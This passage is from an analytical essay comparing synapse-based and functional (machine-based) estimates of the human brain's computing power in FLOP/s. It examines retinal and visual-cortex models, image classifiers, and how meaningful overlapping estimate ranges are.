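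One of the network's developers, the neurobiologist Stephen Baccus, explained its cost in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). The input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each. The first layer has eight channels of 36 by 36 units, and each unit applies a 15-by-15 filter at all 40 time steps. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, and each unit then needs one more operation for its threshold:

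(40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 = 1.87×10^8 FLOP

The second layer adds about 10^7 FLOPs, and the final layer adds 10,816 for each ganglion cell. The network repeats the whole calculation every 10 milliseconds, so predicting one cell's response takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s.

Predicting more cells takes little extra computation because they can share the first two layers. For 2,500 cells, the total rises to 2.24×10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Carlsmith multiplied this lower per-cell figure by a million ganglion cells. If every cell needed its own network, the estimate for the retina would be about 2,000 times higher. He said he was unsure how many cells to assume.

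Carlsmith treated the network from Batty and colleagues differently. It predicts the activity of cells in primate retinas and is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its earlier state back into the calculation. He estimated that it uses about 10^8 FLOP/s and, unsure how this would scale, assigned the whole amount to a single cell. The whole network uses about 200 times less compute than Maheswaranathan's, but its figure in the table is ten times higher because he divided only Maheswaranathan's total among many cells. The top figure of 10^20 depends on this assumption as well as on the largest scaling factor.

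Both networks may also be larger than they need to be. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 processes a larger picture than Maheswaranathan's network, 224 by 224 pixels in colour instead of 50 by 50 in black and white, and names the object in it. When run ten times a second, it uses about half as many FLOP/s as that network. The retinal network updates ten times as often, which explains part of the difference, but Carlsmith thought the comparison suggested that the retinal models were wasteful. Baccus expected a fairly small network to be enough for the retina, and thought he could probably simplify his own by building in some of the retina's non-linear mechanisms.

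There are also reasons to expect that more computation is needed. Baccus's group had not really tested dim light or rapid changes in brightness, and had not checked whether their model reproduced correlations between cells. Baccus also pointed out that if a model misses something important, such as a tiger hiding in the bushes, its overall correlation with the retina may hardly fall. Carlsmith treated the networks as weak evidence for higher brain estimates, and gave them less weight than the estimates he made from the visual cortex.

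### The visual-cortex calculation

The visual-cortex estimate starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image-classification network. Its top five guesses from 1,000 categories include the right label for about 95% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. A trained human annotator did about as well. The earlier example ran this network at the human rate of about ten images per second.

Carlsmith then makes two adjustments. He raises the cost to allow for ways in which human recognition is better, and he divides by the share of the brain that he thinks does comparable work. His middle case assumes that fully human-level recognition would cost 100 times as much. It also assumes that 1% of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of task. He puts the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the relevant share of the brain is 0.01% to 0.1%:

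10^9 FLOP per image × 10 images per second = 10^10 FLOP/s

10^10 FLOP/s × 100 = 10^12 FLOP/s

10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 0.1% = 10^15 FLOP/s

10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 0.01% = 10^16 FLOP/s

In the low case, human-level recognition takes 10 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 and uses 10% of the visual cortex, or 0.1% to 1% of the brain. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In the high case, recognition takes 1,000 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 and uses 1% of V1 (the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins processing signals from the eyes), or 0.003% to 0.03% of the brain. This gives 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

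The estimate grows by a factor of 30,000 from the bottom of the low case to the top of the high case. The correction for human-level performance contributes a factor of 100, and the assumed share of the brain contributes about 300.

The most certain input is the number of operations the classifier performs, which anyone can count from its design. Its accuracy was measured in tests. Vision researchers broadly agree on a rate of ten images per second, although a person takes much longer to assign one of ImageNet's labels. Neuron counts are less certain. A 1995 estimate put the number of neurons in human V1 at about 300 million, but Carlsmith thought newer counts from chimpanzees implied that the true number could be ten times higher. He couldn't find a good count for the whole human visual cortex, so he used a rough range of one to ten billion. The upper figure would be more than half of all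 the neurons in the cortex, and he thought that share was too high.

Each of the three corrections is less well supported than the one before. The factor of ten accounts for input size, because a typical classifier receives about 150,000 numbers while the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The factor of 100 is roughly how much more computation it takes to run BiT-L, a larger classifier that does better on unfamiliar photographs. For the factor of 1,000, Carlsmith says he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air", and he doesn't consider it an upper bound.

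His shares of the visual cortex are also guesses, though he looked for a way to check them. In one set of recordings from monkey V1, only about half the neurons responded to images reliably enough to study. Images accounted for about 28% of the variation in those neurons' activity, and networks trained to recognise objects could explain about half of that. Multiplying the three gives 7%. If we used 7% of V1 instead of 1%, the high case would fall to between 4×10^15 and 4×10^16 FLOP/s.

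I would not put much weight on that correction, because how well a network explains variation in activity is a poor measure of how much work it has replaced.

 
Konrad Kording made a similar point to Carlsmith: one simple fact about a computer can account for half the variation in its transistors' activity.

The starting estimate of 10^10 FLOP/s may be too high. Many of a classifier's operations multiply by zero or add zero, and the chip maker Cerebras has estimated that 50% to 98% of multiplications are wasted. Carlsmith's synapse-based estimate leaves out idle synapses, and leaving out the classifier's operations on zeros in the same way could lower the 10^10 figure by a factor of 2 to 50.

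### Speech, translation, sound and the cerebellum

Drexler also starts with an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP/s, but his estimate for the brain is only 10^13 FLOP/s. He assumes that the classifier's task would take 1% of the visual cortex, and that the visual cortex is more than 10% of the brain. He makes no correction for human-level performance.

Drexler defines these shares by activity instead of tissue. Each share is the fraction of the brain's activity at a given moment that a neural system would need to do the machine's task, leaving out the formation of long-term memories. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to transcribe one person talking. Drexler supposes that the equivalent work takes a tenth of the brain's hearing and language areas, or 0.1% of the whole brain. Google's translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to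 translate one sentence per second, and he supposes that people use as much as 1% of their brain activity to translate at the same level.

Drexler's argument needs only a rough estimate of the share of the brain's activity that a task takes. The classifier uses one hundred-thousandth of the capacity of a 10^15 FLOP/s computer. For the brain to have more capacity than that computer, the same task would have to take less than one hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity. Drexler finds this implausible, especially across several tasks. For the early stages of vision, he thinks it would be hard to defend any share below 0.1% or above 10%.

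The argument is much weaker if the machines perform worse than people. If human-level recognition takes 100 times as much computation as the classifier, as in Carlsmith's middle case, the brain would have more computing power than the computer whenever the task took less than 0.1% of the brain's activity, and 0.1% is the share Drexler uses. He acknowledges that the translation system represents meaning only in a very limited way.

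Kurzweil's estimate based on hearing draws on the work of Lloyd Watts, who built programs that imitate parts of the auditory system. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil said that the regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. His total of 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain is therefore an upper limit under these assumptions, since a larger share would give a smaller total.

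His cerebellum estimate uses a simulation from the University of Texas, which needed about 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron. Multiplying that by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 calculations per second. But the cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons is eight times its share of the mass, so using the simulation to estimate the cerebellum alone and then scaling up by mass gives about 8×10^15 for the whole brain.

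### The wheelbarrow question

All of these calculations assume that a machine's task corresponds to some definite share of a brain. Carlsmith doubts this assumption more than he doubts any particular number. Adapting an analogy from Nick Beckstead, he asks "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He isn't sure that even "at least a millionth" is a sensible answer, because there may be no true fraction.

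Drexler recognises that the comparison between image classifiers and the visual cortex is ambiguous, but he thinks the ambiguity is limited, and his argument depends on this. If the two do things too different to compare, even a cautious lower bound is meaningless, and widening the range doesn't help.

The visual cortex does much more than label pictures. A mouse's movements affect the same V1 neurons that represent what it sees. V1 also responds differently to identical images depending on where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. In people, V1 can fill in a missing stage of an apparent movement. Its neurons keep learning, whereas a typical classifier's weights stay fixed after training. The neuroscientist Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that labelling a picture's main object uses only a small part of the visual system's abilities, which also include understanding a three-dimensional space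 that one can move through.

Meister doubted that neuroscientists would have much success assigning a function to each small region of the brain. Regions are so heavily connected that a signal injected into one soon appears in many others. He thought the retina was an easier case because it has the fairly clear job of supplying all the brain's visual input. Choosing a region for a functional estimate therefore involves a trade-off, since the retina has the clearer function but the visual cortex is more like the rest of the brain.

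Image classifiers resemble the visual cortex in some ways. Units in their early layers detect edges, as many V1 neurons do, and other units detect curves and colours, which researchers have traditionally associated with area V4. Networks trained only to recognise objects can predict a good deal of the activity in several visual areas. Researchers have also used such networks to design images that drive V4 neurons beyond their usual firing rates.

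Yamins and DiCarlo suggested in 2016 that there may be only a few efficiently learnable ways to recognise objects, and that brains and artificial neural networks therefore arrive at similar ones. If so, it makes some sense to say that an image classifier does part of the visual cortex's work, though it would still be hard to say how large a part.

### What counts as human level

A classifier that matches people on ImageNet can do much worse elsewhere. Tiny changes to a picture that a person might not notice can make the classifier mislabel it. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, earlier classifiers' performance fell by 40% to 45%. By 2020, BiT-L had reached 80% accuracy on this test when allowed five guesses, so Carlsmith based his middle case on the amount of computation BiT-L uses.

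People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, as well as specific objects such as their own mug. It isn't clear where recognition ends and other kinds of thinking begin. Seeing a dog and seeing a dog one loves may use many of the same visual features, but the second involves more than choosing a label.

When people saw images for only a fifth of a second, networks beat them by more than five percentage points on the kind of pictures the networks had trained on. People generally did better than the networks on altered images. Carlsmith found the human advantages more impressive overall, but noted that a machine can count as human-level without making the same mistakes as a person.

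The choice of task matters as much as the standard. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels several objects in one picture, uses 3×10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Using it in the middle case, with nothing else changed, would give 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. Finding objects may account for a larger share of the visual cortex than labelling a picture, which would lower the total, but nobody knows by how much.

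Larger classifiers raise the same problem. A forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, uses CoAtNet-7, which needs 2.6×10^12 FLOP per image. That is 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2 needs, and more than Carlsmith's largest correction allows for. The post assumes that CoAtNet-7 replaces all of V1 and scales up by neuron count to get 8×10^15 FLOP/s. If it replaced only 1% of V1, as in Carlsmith's high case, the result would be 8×10^17 FLOP/s.

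The post's author eventually rejected the assumption that the network covers V1's work. The eye has about 120 million rods, one type of light receptor, while the network's input has about 250,000 pixels. The visual system also has to combine blurred glimpses as the eyes move and interpret how a scene changes over time.

CoAtNet-7 is one design, and it may use far more compute than its task requires. If a company builds a larger classifier to gain a little accuracy, the estimate for the brain will rise even though nobody has learned anything new about brains. A more efficient design would likewise lower the estimate.

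### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

Researchers can avoid some of the argument about tasks by training networks to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice watching videos. They trained the main part of their network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice. They then kept that part fixed and fitted only the remaining parts to new animals.

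On data from an earlier study, the network design predicted activity 25% to 46% more accurately than the previous best model. The version trained on many mice also needed less data from each new mouse. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score given the noise in the recordings, it passed 0.65 with under 30 minutes of video, while networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The multi-mouse version also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos.

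The network receives data on the mouse's running and pupil size along with the video, which partly answers the objection that V1 responds to more than images. Removing these data reduced accuracy by only 2.8%, which suggests that these two influences add little to the difficulty of predicting visual responses. Other influences, such as the mouse's expectations about where it is, could matter more.

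Accurate predictions don't establish that a network works the way the cortex does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) found that the model from Wang and colleagues processes stimuli differently from the mouse, which makes it only a "partial digital twin". *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared several model designs for mouse V1 and found that predictive accuracy did not fully describe what the models represented internally.

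A functional estimate doesn't require the machine to work like a brain. But similar internal processing was one of the better reasons to think a classifier replaces a definite share of the visual cortex, so evidence that the two work differently makes the wheelbarrow question harder to dismiss.

Coverage also varies between brain areas. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) kept only monkey neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with their average actual responses. That left 84% of the neurons recorded in V1 but only 52% of those in V4, which handles more complex features.

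The most useful recent evidence about how much computation it takes to predict V1 responses comes from Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025). In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, they looked for the smallest network that would predict these responses well. They recorded more than 29,000 neurons in mice and analysed the roughly 14,500 that responded reliably to images. A network with four convolutional layers explained 73% of the explainable variation, and one with two layers explained 71%. For monkey V1, two layers explained 56%, compared with 50% for an earlier five-layer model. At least some of the earlier networks were therefore deeper than necessary.

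Du and colleagues then reduced the first layer to 16 filters and fitted a separate small network to each neuron. The second layer needed an average of 32 filters for a mouse neuron and seven for a monkey neuron, compared with 320 when all the neurons shared one network. Modeling a whole region with these separate networks could still take more computation in total, because many neurons can share the computation done by one large network, as with the retina.

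They also trained two-layer networks to label small versions of ImageNet pictures. The best got 39% right on the first guess, close to the 43% of AlexNet, an older and deeper classifier, but far from human performance. If two layers can capture most of what models have so far predicted about V1, the later layers of a good classifier probably do work that the brain does outside V1. Carlsmith's high case multiplies the classifier's entire compute by 1,000 and assigns the result to 1% of V1. On this evidence, 1% looks too small, although 44% of the explainable variation in monkey V1 remains unexplained, and these experiments used only still images.

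## What counts as agreement, and whether the ranges meet it

Agreement between the two methods could mean that their ranges overlap, that their central values are close (say, within a factor of ten), or that one range lies entirely inside the other. The synapse-based range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The three main functional ranges to compare with it come from Moravec's retina estimate, the visual cortex, and the networks that predict the retina's signals.

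### Applying the three standards

The sensible centre for ranges this wide is the midpoint of the exponents, which is 10^15 for the synapse-based range. An ordinary average of its two ends would give 5×10^16, half the maximum.

| Functional range | Lowest to highest | Part shared with the synapse-based range | Centre | Gap between centres | Does one range contain the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
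| Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 3×10^13 | 30-fold | No |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 | All of it | 2×10^15 | 2-fold | Yes |
| Retinal networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^18 | 1,000-fold | No |
| All three pooled | 10^12 to 10^20 | All of it | 10^16 | 10-fold | Yes |

The visual-cortex range meets all three standards, at least approximately. It starts at the same point as the synapse-based range and ends three times higher. The two retina-based ranges overlap with the synapse-based range only at one end, Moravec's at the bottom and the networks' at the top. They don't overlap with each other, although both are based on the same tissue.

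Pooling the functional estimates hides their disagreement with the synapse-based range. The pooled range covers eight orders of magnitude, so it easily contains the synapse-based range. Its centre is only ten times higher than the synapse-based centre because Moravec's estimate and the estimates from retinal networks fall on opposite sides of the synapse-based range.

Even the good match for the visual cortex would not reveal a tenfold error in one of the most important inputs. The top of that range depends on Carlsmith's guess that fully human-level recognition might take 1,000 times as much computation as a classifier uses. If he had guessed 10,000, the range would have ended at 3×10^18 with a centre of about 5×10^15, and it would still have met all three standards.

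Two ranges can also overlap while the assumptions behind them conflict. Carlsmith splits the synapse-based range into 10^13 to 10^15 for simple models and 10^15 to 10^17 for more complicated ones. If someone accepts the simple models and also his high case for the visual cortex, which gives 3×10^16 to 3×10^17, the bottom of the second estimate is 30 times the top of the first. He describes his choices of "low" and "high" as "neither principled nor fully independent", so the ends aren't confidence limits, and no standard statistical test applies to them.

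Some claims of agreement are looser still. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting paper, describes Carlsmith's four methods as converging on about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. But those two numbers come from his overall conclusion, and his methods don't converge on the range between them. Two versions of one method give estimates that don't overlap. The first compares how fast the brain and a V100 chip move information, and suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain. The second, by AI Impacts, uses the ratio of communication to computation in eight supercomputers and gives 10^16 to 3×10^17. The energy method gives only an upper limit, so it is compatible with any lower estimate.

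### How often wide ranges overlap by chance

Overlap between the ranges proves little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each method's centre could fall anywhere between 10^10 and 10^22 FLOP/s, independently of the other and with every exponent equally likely, while the ranges kept their actual widths. These limits are only for illustration, though the upper one is close to Carlsmith's highest energy ceiling, 7×10^21 FLOP/s.

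Two ranges overlap if the distance between their centres is no more than half the width of one plus half the width of the other. The synapse-based range extends 2 orders of magnitude on either side of its centre, and the visual-cortex range extends about 2.24. Their centres can therefore be up to 4.24 orders of magnitude apart. If *d* is this greatest allowed distance and *L* is the full span of possible centres, here 12 orders of magnitude, the chance of an overlap is:

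1 − (1 − *d*/*L*)²

To see why, draw a square with sides of length *L*, and mark the possible positions of one centre along the bottom and those of the other up the side. Each point in the square is then one possible pair of centres. The pairs more than *d* apart fill two triangles in opposite corners, and the two triangles fit together into a smaller square with sides of length *L* − *d*. Its share of the whole area is (1 − *d*/*L*)², and every other pair overlaps. For the synapse-based and visual-cortex ranges:

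1 − (1 − 4.24/12)² = 0.58

So two methods unrelated to the brain or to each other would produce overlapping ranges 58% of the time. The pooled functional range extends 4 orders of magnitude on either side of its centre, which makes *d* equal to 6 and raises the chance of overlap to 75%.

The other standards are harder to meet. The centres would fall within one order of magnitude of each other about 16% of the time. The visual-cortex range is barely wider than the synapse-based range, so it would contain that range only about 4% of the time. The pooled range would contain it 31% of the time.

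All of these results depend on how far apart the centres could have been:

| Possible centres | Synapse-based and visual-cortex ranges overlap | Synapse-based and pooled ranges overlap | Centres within one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 to 10^20 | 78% | 94% | 23% |
| 10^10 to 10^22 | 58% | 75% | 16% |
| 10^10 to 10^30 | 38% | 51% | 10% |

An overlap should be more surprising if you began by thinking the answer could be almost anything than if you already expected a figure near 10^15. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a brain run from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail, so a very wide starting range isn't absurd. But few people would give every exponent in that range equal weight, and if estimates tend to cluster around familiar numbers, overlaps will be more common than the table suggests.

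The formula also favours uncertain estimates, because an author who knows less should give a wider range, and a wider range is more likely to overlap with another. Close centres are therefore better evidence of agreement. The synapse-based and visual-cortex centres differ by only a factor of two, but the visual-cortex range was one of three functional ranges that could have matched. If all four centres fell at random between 10^10 and 10^22, at least one of the three functional centres would land within a factor of ten of the synapse-based one about 41% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the methods' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when one author chose the guesses behind both ranges.

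### When both budgets are enough

Each estimate is meant to give enough computing power to do what the brain does, so a synapse-based figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and a functional figure of 10^18 FLOP/s can both be right. All three standards instead treat the estimates as measurements of the same quantity.

Contradicting the lower figure would require showing that 10^15 is too little. Functional estimates can't easily do this, because a working machine shows that an amount of computation is enough for its task, not whether less would do. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* acknowledges that the comparison gives no sharp bounds and can't show whether other algorithms could do the same things with much less computation.

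Beniaguev and colleagues came closer than most to arguing that a large amount of computation is necessary. Before choosing their seven-layer network, they tried many fully connected networks, both deep and wide, and found none that imitated the simulated neuron well. But their search did not cover every design, and Spieler and colleagues later used a different one to match the same simulated cell with roughly a thousandth of the computation.

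If two estimates both correctly give enough computing power to do what the brain does, the lower one makes the higher one unnecessary, and their average has no clear meaning. The higher estimate is useful mainly in case the lower one is wrong. If one-FLOP synapses leave out something essential, a model that needs 10^14 FLOP/s may fail, while a more detailed one that uses 10^17 FLOP/s may still work.

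Close agreement also does not show that either figure is near the minimum. Carlsmith describes a transistor-by-transistor emulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor with a clock speed of about 1 MHz. The emulation ran at about 1 kHz on a computer with a clock speed of about 1 GHz, so each tick of the old chip took roughly a million ticks of the new one. Suppose one investigator estimated the 6502's computing power by counting its transistors, and another by emulating a tenth of the chip in this way and multiplying by ten. Their estimates could match closely, and both would be far too high.

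A one-sided test suits sufficient budgets better than any of the three standards. The test is whether the functional estimates give any reason to think the synapse-based budget is too small. Carlsmith uses the visual cortex in roughly this way, as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low. He points out that getting well above 10^17 requires assuming that the image classifier uses only about 0.1% of the computation of a model that would cover 1% of the primary visual cortex.

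Moravec's estimate does better on this test than on the three standards. If his programs did the retina's job and the retina were representative of the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough even with his largest scaling factor. The estimates based on retinal networks do worse, since most of their range lies above 10^17 FLOP/s, but they would be evidence against the synapse-based budget only if smaller networks couldn't do the same work.

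The argument changes if the machine also has to work like a brain. Shiller describes Carlsmith's 10^15 as the computation needed to replicate "brain-like competence in a brain-like way". Carlsmith gives a median of about 10^15 for one type of brain-like model, but his main conclusion sets no condition on how the machine works. The amount of computation needed is more definite for a specific type of model, so two estimates of it could conflict. An image classifier would then be poor evidence either way, because its designers never required it to work like a brain.

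### Copying cells or doing their work

The estimates vary more with what the model has to do than with the method. Both methods tend to give lower figures for a model that has to perform the brain's tasks than for one that has to reproduce the outputs of individual cells.

| Method | Aim: perform the task | Aim: reproduce cells' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model the brain's parts | 10^13 to 10^17 (synapse-based range) | 2×10^18 to 2×10^21 (networks that imitate a cortical cell) |
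| Scale up a machine | 10^12 to 10^15 (Moravec); 10^13 to 3×10^17 (visual cortex) | 10^16 to 10^20 (retinal networks) |

The retina gives the clearest comparison. The networks that predict its spikes need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec's programs. Carlsmith applies the same scaling factors to all of them, so the entire gap comes from the retina estimates.

There are exceptions in both directions. An object-detecting network performs a task, yet it would give an estimate of 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 in Carlsmith's middle case. Some models that need little computation reproduce cells' outputs fairly well. In 2012, Nirenberg and Pandarinath imitated the mouse retina with linear-nonlinear models, which add up weighted inputs and pass the total through a simple curve. They reported that the brain would interpret the artificial signals as the same images 90% of the time. In a 2016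 talk, Meister described a similar model whose predictions had an 80% correlation with a retina's responses to a natural film. The retina's own responses to repeated showings had a correlation of about 85% to 90% with each other.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives another high figure, 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s, for a different reason. It estimates what the brain could do if every neuron fired at full speed, which the brain's energy supply would never permit. It assigns 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP to each firing of a neuron and assumes 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second, the fastest rate that a neuron's recovery time allows. At Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 firing per second, the same calculation would give about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, the lower half of the synapse-based range.

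### Why copying cells takes more computation

One explanation is that cells do many things that don't matter to the task. In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Meister called some features of cells "accidents of implementation". A model must reproduce the effects of these accidents to match a cell's output, but a program can ignore them and still do the cell's job.

Small circuits provide some evidence for this. One locust neuron helps the insect jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think electrical processes in its branches and cell body carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication, which a program could do directly in a few steps. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from a crustacean's stomach. Versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced very similar rhythms, so a program doesn't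 need to copy one animal's settings exactly to produce the right behaviour.

Exact spike times may also be unimportant for many tasks. When Izhikevich and Edelman changed a single spike in a large brain simulation, the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. Real brains keep working even though noise constantly shifts their spikes, which suggests they don't depend on such exact patterns. But some tasks do depend on precise timing. An owl, for example, locates sounds using neurons that respond to timing differences of less than 10 millionths of a second.

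Another explanation is that the task-based estimates leave out too much processing. Moravec's programs, for example, cover only some of what the retina does. Carlsmith says he would be somewhat surprised if the missing functions accounted for four or five orders of magnitude, assuming Moravec correctly estimated the computing power needed for the functions he included. Pearlmutter expected those estimates to be accurate.

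A task-based estimate depends on the task chosen, and an unsuitable task can make it far too low. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Scaling up from that comparison would suggest that a pocket calculator could outperform the brain. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test because evolution would have favoured brains that do it efficiently.

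The third possibility is that the networks that copy cells use more computation than they need. Carlsmith notes that networks trained to predict neurons tend to use a lot of computation, and that this could mean either that the networks are too large or that simpler models miss something. For the simulated pyramidal cell in Beniaguev's work, Carlsmith very roughly estimates that running the original biological simulation for every neuron would take 10^24 FLOP/s. The seven-layer network lowers this to 2×10^21, and the later, smaller model to about 2×10^18. The whole reduction, about six orders of magnitude, came from better ways of imitating the same cell.

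An estimate also depends on which biological processes it has to reproduce. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reports that a network with a single hidden unit can fully capture a simple integrate-and-fire neuron. The pyramidal cell needed seven layers only because of its NMDA receptors, whose effects are slow and depend on voltage. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the estimate for the whole brain similarly rises by orders of magnitude when it includes processing in dendrites and then slower chemical and glial processes.

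Inefficient models probably explain a good part of the split, since the computation needed to imitate the pyramidal cell has already fallen so far. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because even the least demanding of those three models is still well above the top of the synapse-based range. Researchers could learn more by shrinking the retinal networks until their predictions got noticeably worse, and by building a program that did everything the retina is known to do without trying to match its spikes. If the shrunken networks and the program needed similar amounts of computation, the present gap would mostly reflect inefficient networks and incomplete tasks. If the amounts stayed far apart, most of the computation in the retinal networks would be used to reproduce details that the task doesn't need.

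The right standard depends on what the machine replaces. An artificial retina has to send signals that the rest of a living brain can interpret, so it needs to come reasonably close to the original spikes. A machine that replaces the whole brain has no remaining brain to communicate with, so it only has to produce the right speech and movement. Meister estimated that various kinds of human movement carry just 10 to 40 bits of information per second. But a small output can still take a lot of computation. Factoring one number of about 800 bits took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core, even though the answer is no longer than the number itself.

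## Both methods applied to the same object

Whole-brain comparisons depend on scaling factors, and for the retina the choice of factor can change the result a thousandfold. Applying both methods to the same object avoids this scaling. The object can also be simpler than a human brain, such as a computer chip with a known capacity or a fly brain that researchers have simulated neuron by neuron.

### The retina

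Moravec's programs for detecting edges and movements put the retina's work at 10^9 calculations per second. Sarpeshkar counted synapses instead. He listed about a billion of them, assigned each one multiplication, and assumed that the retina computes 12 times per second:

10^9 synapses × 1 FLOP × 12 times per second = 1.2×10^10 FLOP/s

He meant this as a minimum, though Carlsmith found little justification for it in the passage he consulted.

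The usual synapse-based calculation doesn't fit the retina well, because many of its cells, including the light receptors, don't spike. They release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage, so a program has to recalculate their synapses at fixed intervals. Twelve times per second is slow, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. Updating every synapse every 10 milliseconds, the time step in Maheswaranathan's network, would raise Sarpeshkar's figure to 10^11 FLOP/s, and updating every millisecond would raise it to 10^12.

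Another option is to count cells. Meister told Open Philanthropy that "point neuron" models, which ignore a cell's shape, predict the retina's output well when connected by simple synapses. He thought a model of the whole retina would need at most one per cell, and probably fewer because the retina is so regular. The retina has roughly 10^8 signalling cells. If each one needs Izhikevich's model, at 13 FLOP per millisecond, the total is about 10^12 FLOP/s. Meister expected adaptation to changing light to add little computation, because a model with three variables already describes it fairly well.

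| How the estimate treats the retina | Cost per second |
|---|---|
| Edge and movement detection (Moravec) | 10^9 calculations |
| One multiplication per synapse, 12 times per second (Sarpeshkar) | 10^10 FLOP |
| One Izhikevich model per cell | 10^12 FLOP |
| Spike-predicting network (Maheswaranathan) | 10^13 FLOP |
| Spike-predicting network (Batty) | 10^14 FLOP |

These figures span five orders of magnitude before anyone scales them up. The estimates that count synapses or cells fall between Moravec's functional estimate and the ones from spike-predicting networks, so the functional estimates for this tissue differ more from each other than from the synapse-based estimate.

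A working artificial retina could show that one of the smaller estimates of computing power is enough, but nobody has built a good one. Meister said that after 30 years, people with retinal implants were still functionally blind and could distinguish letters only if the letters filled their whole visual field. He blamed the electrodes, which stimulate many nerve fibres at once without anyone knowing in advance which kinds of cell they will reach, rather than a lack of computation. The implants' failure is therefore almost no evidence about whether 10^9 or 10^13 is closer to what a retina needs.

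### The primary visual cortex

The synapse-based inputs that Carlsmith used for the whole brain also work for V1, with its 3×10^8 to 3×10^9 neurons:

Low end: 3×10^8 neurons × 1,000 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 3×10^10 FLOP/s

High end: 3×10^9 neurons × 10,000 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 3×10^15 FLOP/s

This range is ten times wider than the one for the whole brain, because researchers know the brain's total number of neurons much better than V1's. Counts for chimpanzees also disagree, with one study finding 675 million neurons in all of V1 and another finding 737 million in a single hemisphere.

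The number of synapses per neuron is also uncertain. The usual average is lowered by the cerebellum's granule cells, which have few synapses. Lennie's figures for the cortex imply about 17,000 synapses per neuron, above the top of the standard range. But neurons are up to 3.5 times as dense in V1 as in some other parts of the cortex. If the number of synapses per cubic millimetre is similar throughout the cortex, a V1 neuron could have as few as 5,000.

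More complicated neuron models might not raise the estimate much. Meister acknowledged that one point neuron can't capture everything a pyramidal cell does, because the far end of its dendritic tree behaves differently from the part near the cell body. But he thought two point neurons would capture this fairly well. That would roughly double the computation, a much smaller increase than the seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues would require.

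An image classifier running at human speed uses 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's corrections for human-level performance raise this to between 10^11 and 10^13 FLOP/s. The uncorrected figure is a third of the synapse-based minimum, and the corrected range falls within the synapse-based range.

The apparent agreement between the two methods would be hard to avoid. Dividing the corrected figures by the share of V1 that human-level recognition uses gives an estimate for all of V1. Shares of 100%, 10% and 1% give estimates from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP/s, all inside the synapse-based range. Even with the highest corrected figure, the estimate would exceed that range only if recognition used less than about 0.3% of V1.

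Restricting the comparison to V1 removes the guess about V1's share of the brain, but we still have to guess how much of V1's work the classifier does. To solve this problem, researchers would need either a program that does everything V1 does, rather than just a better classifier, or a synapse-based range so much narrower that some guesses could put the functional estimate outside it.

### Chips of known capacity

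We can check estimates of a computer chip's computing power because, unlike with brain regions, we know how much computation the chip performs. As the V100 example showed, counting one operation per transistor per clock tick can overestimate a chip's capacity 200,000-fold.

The 6502 is small enough to study in more detail. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors in a virtually identical chip. Hobbyists had photographed the chip's layers and reconstructed its wiring, much as neuroscientists map the connections in a brain. The simulation is accurate enough to run classic video games.

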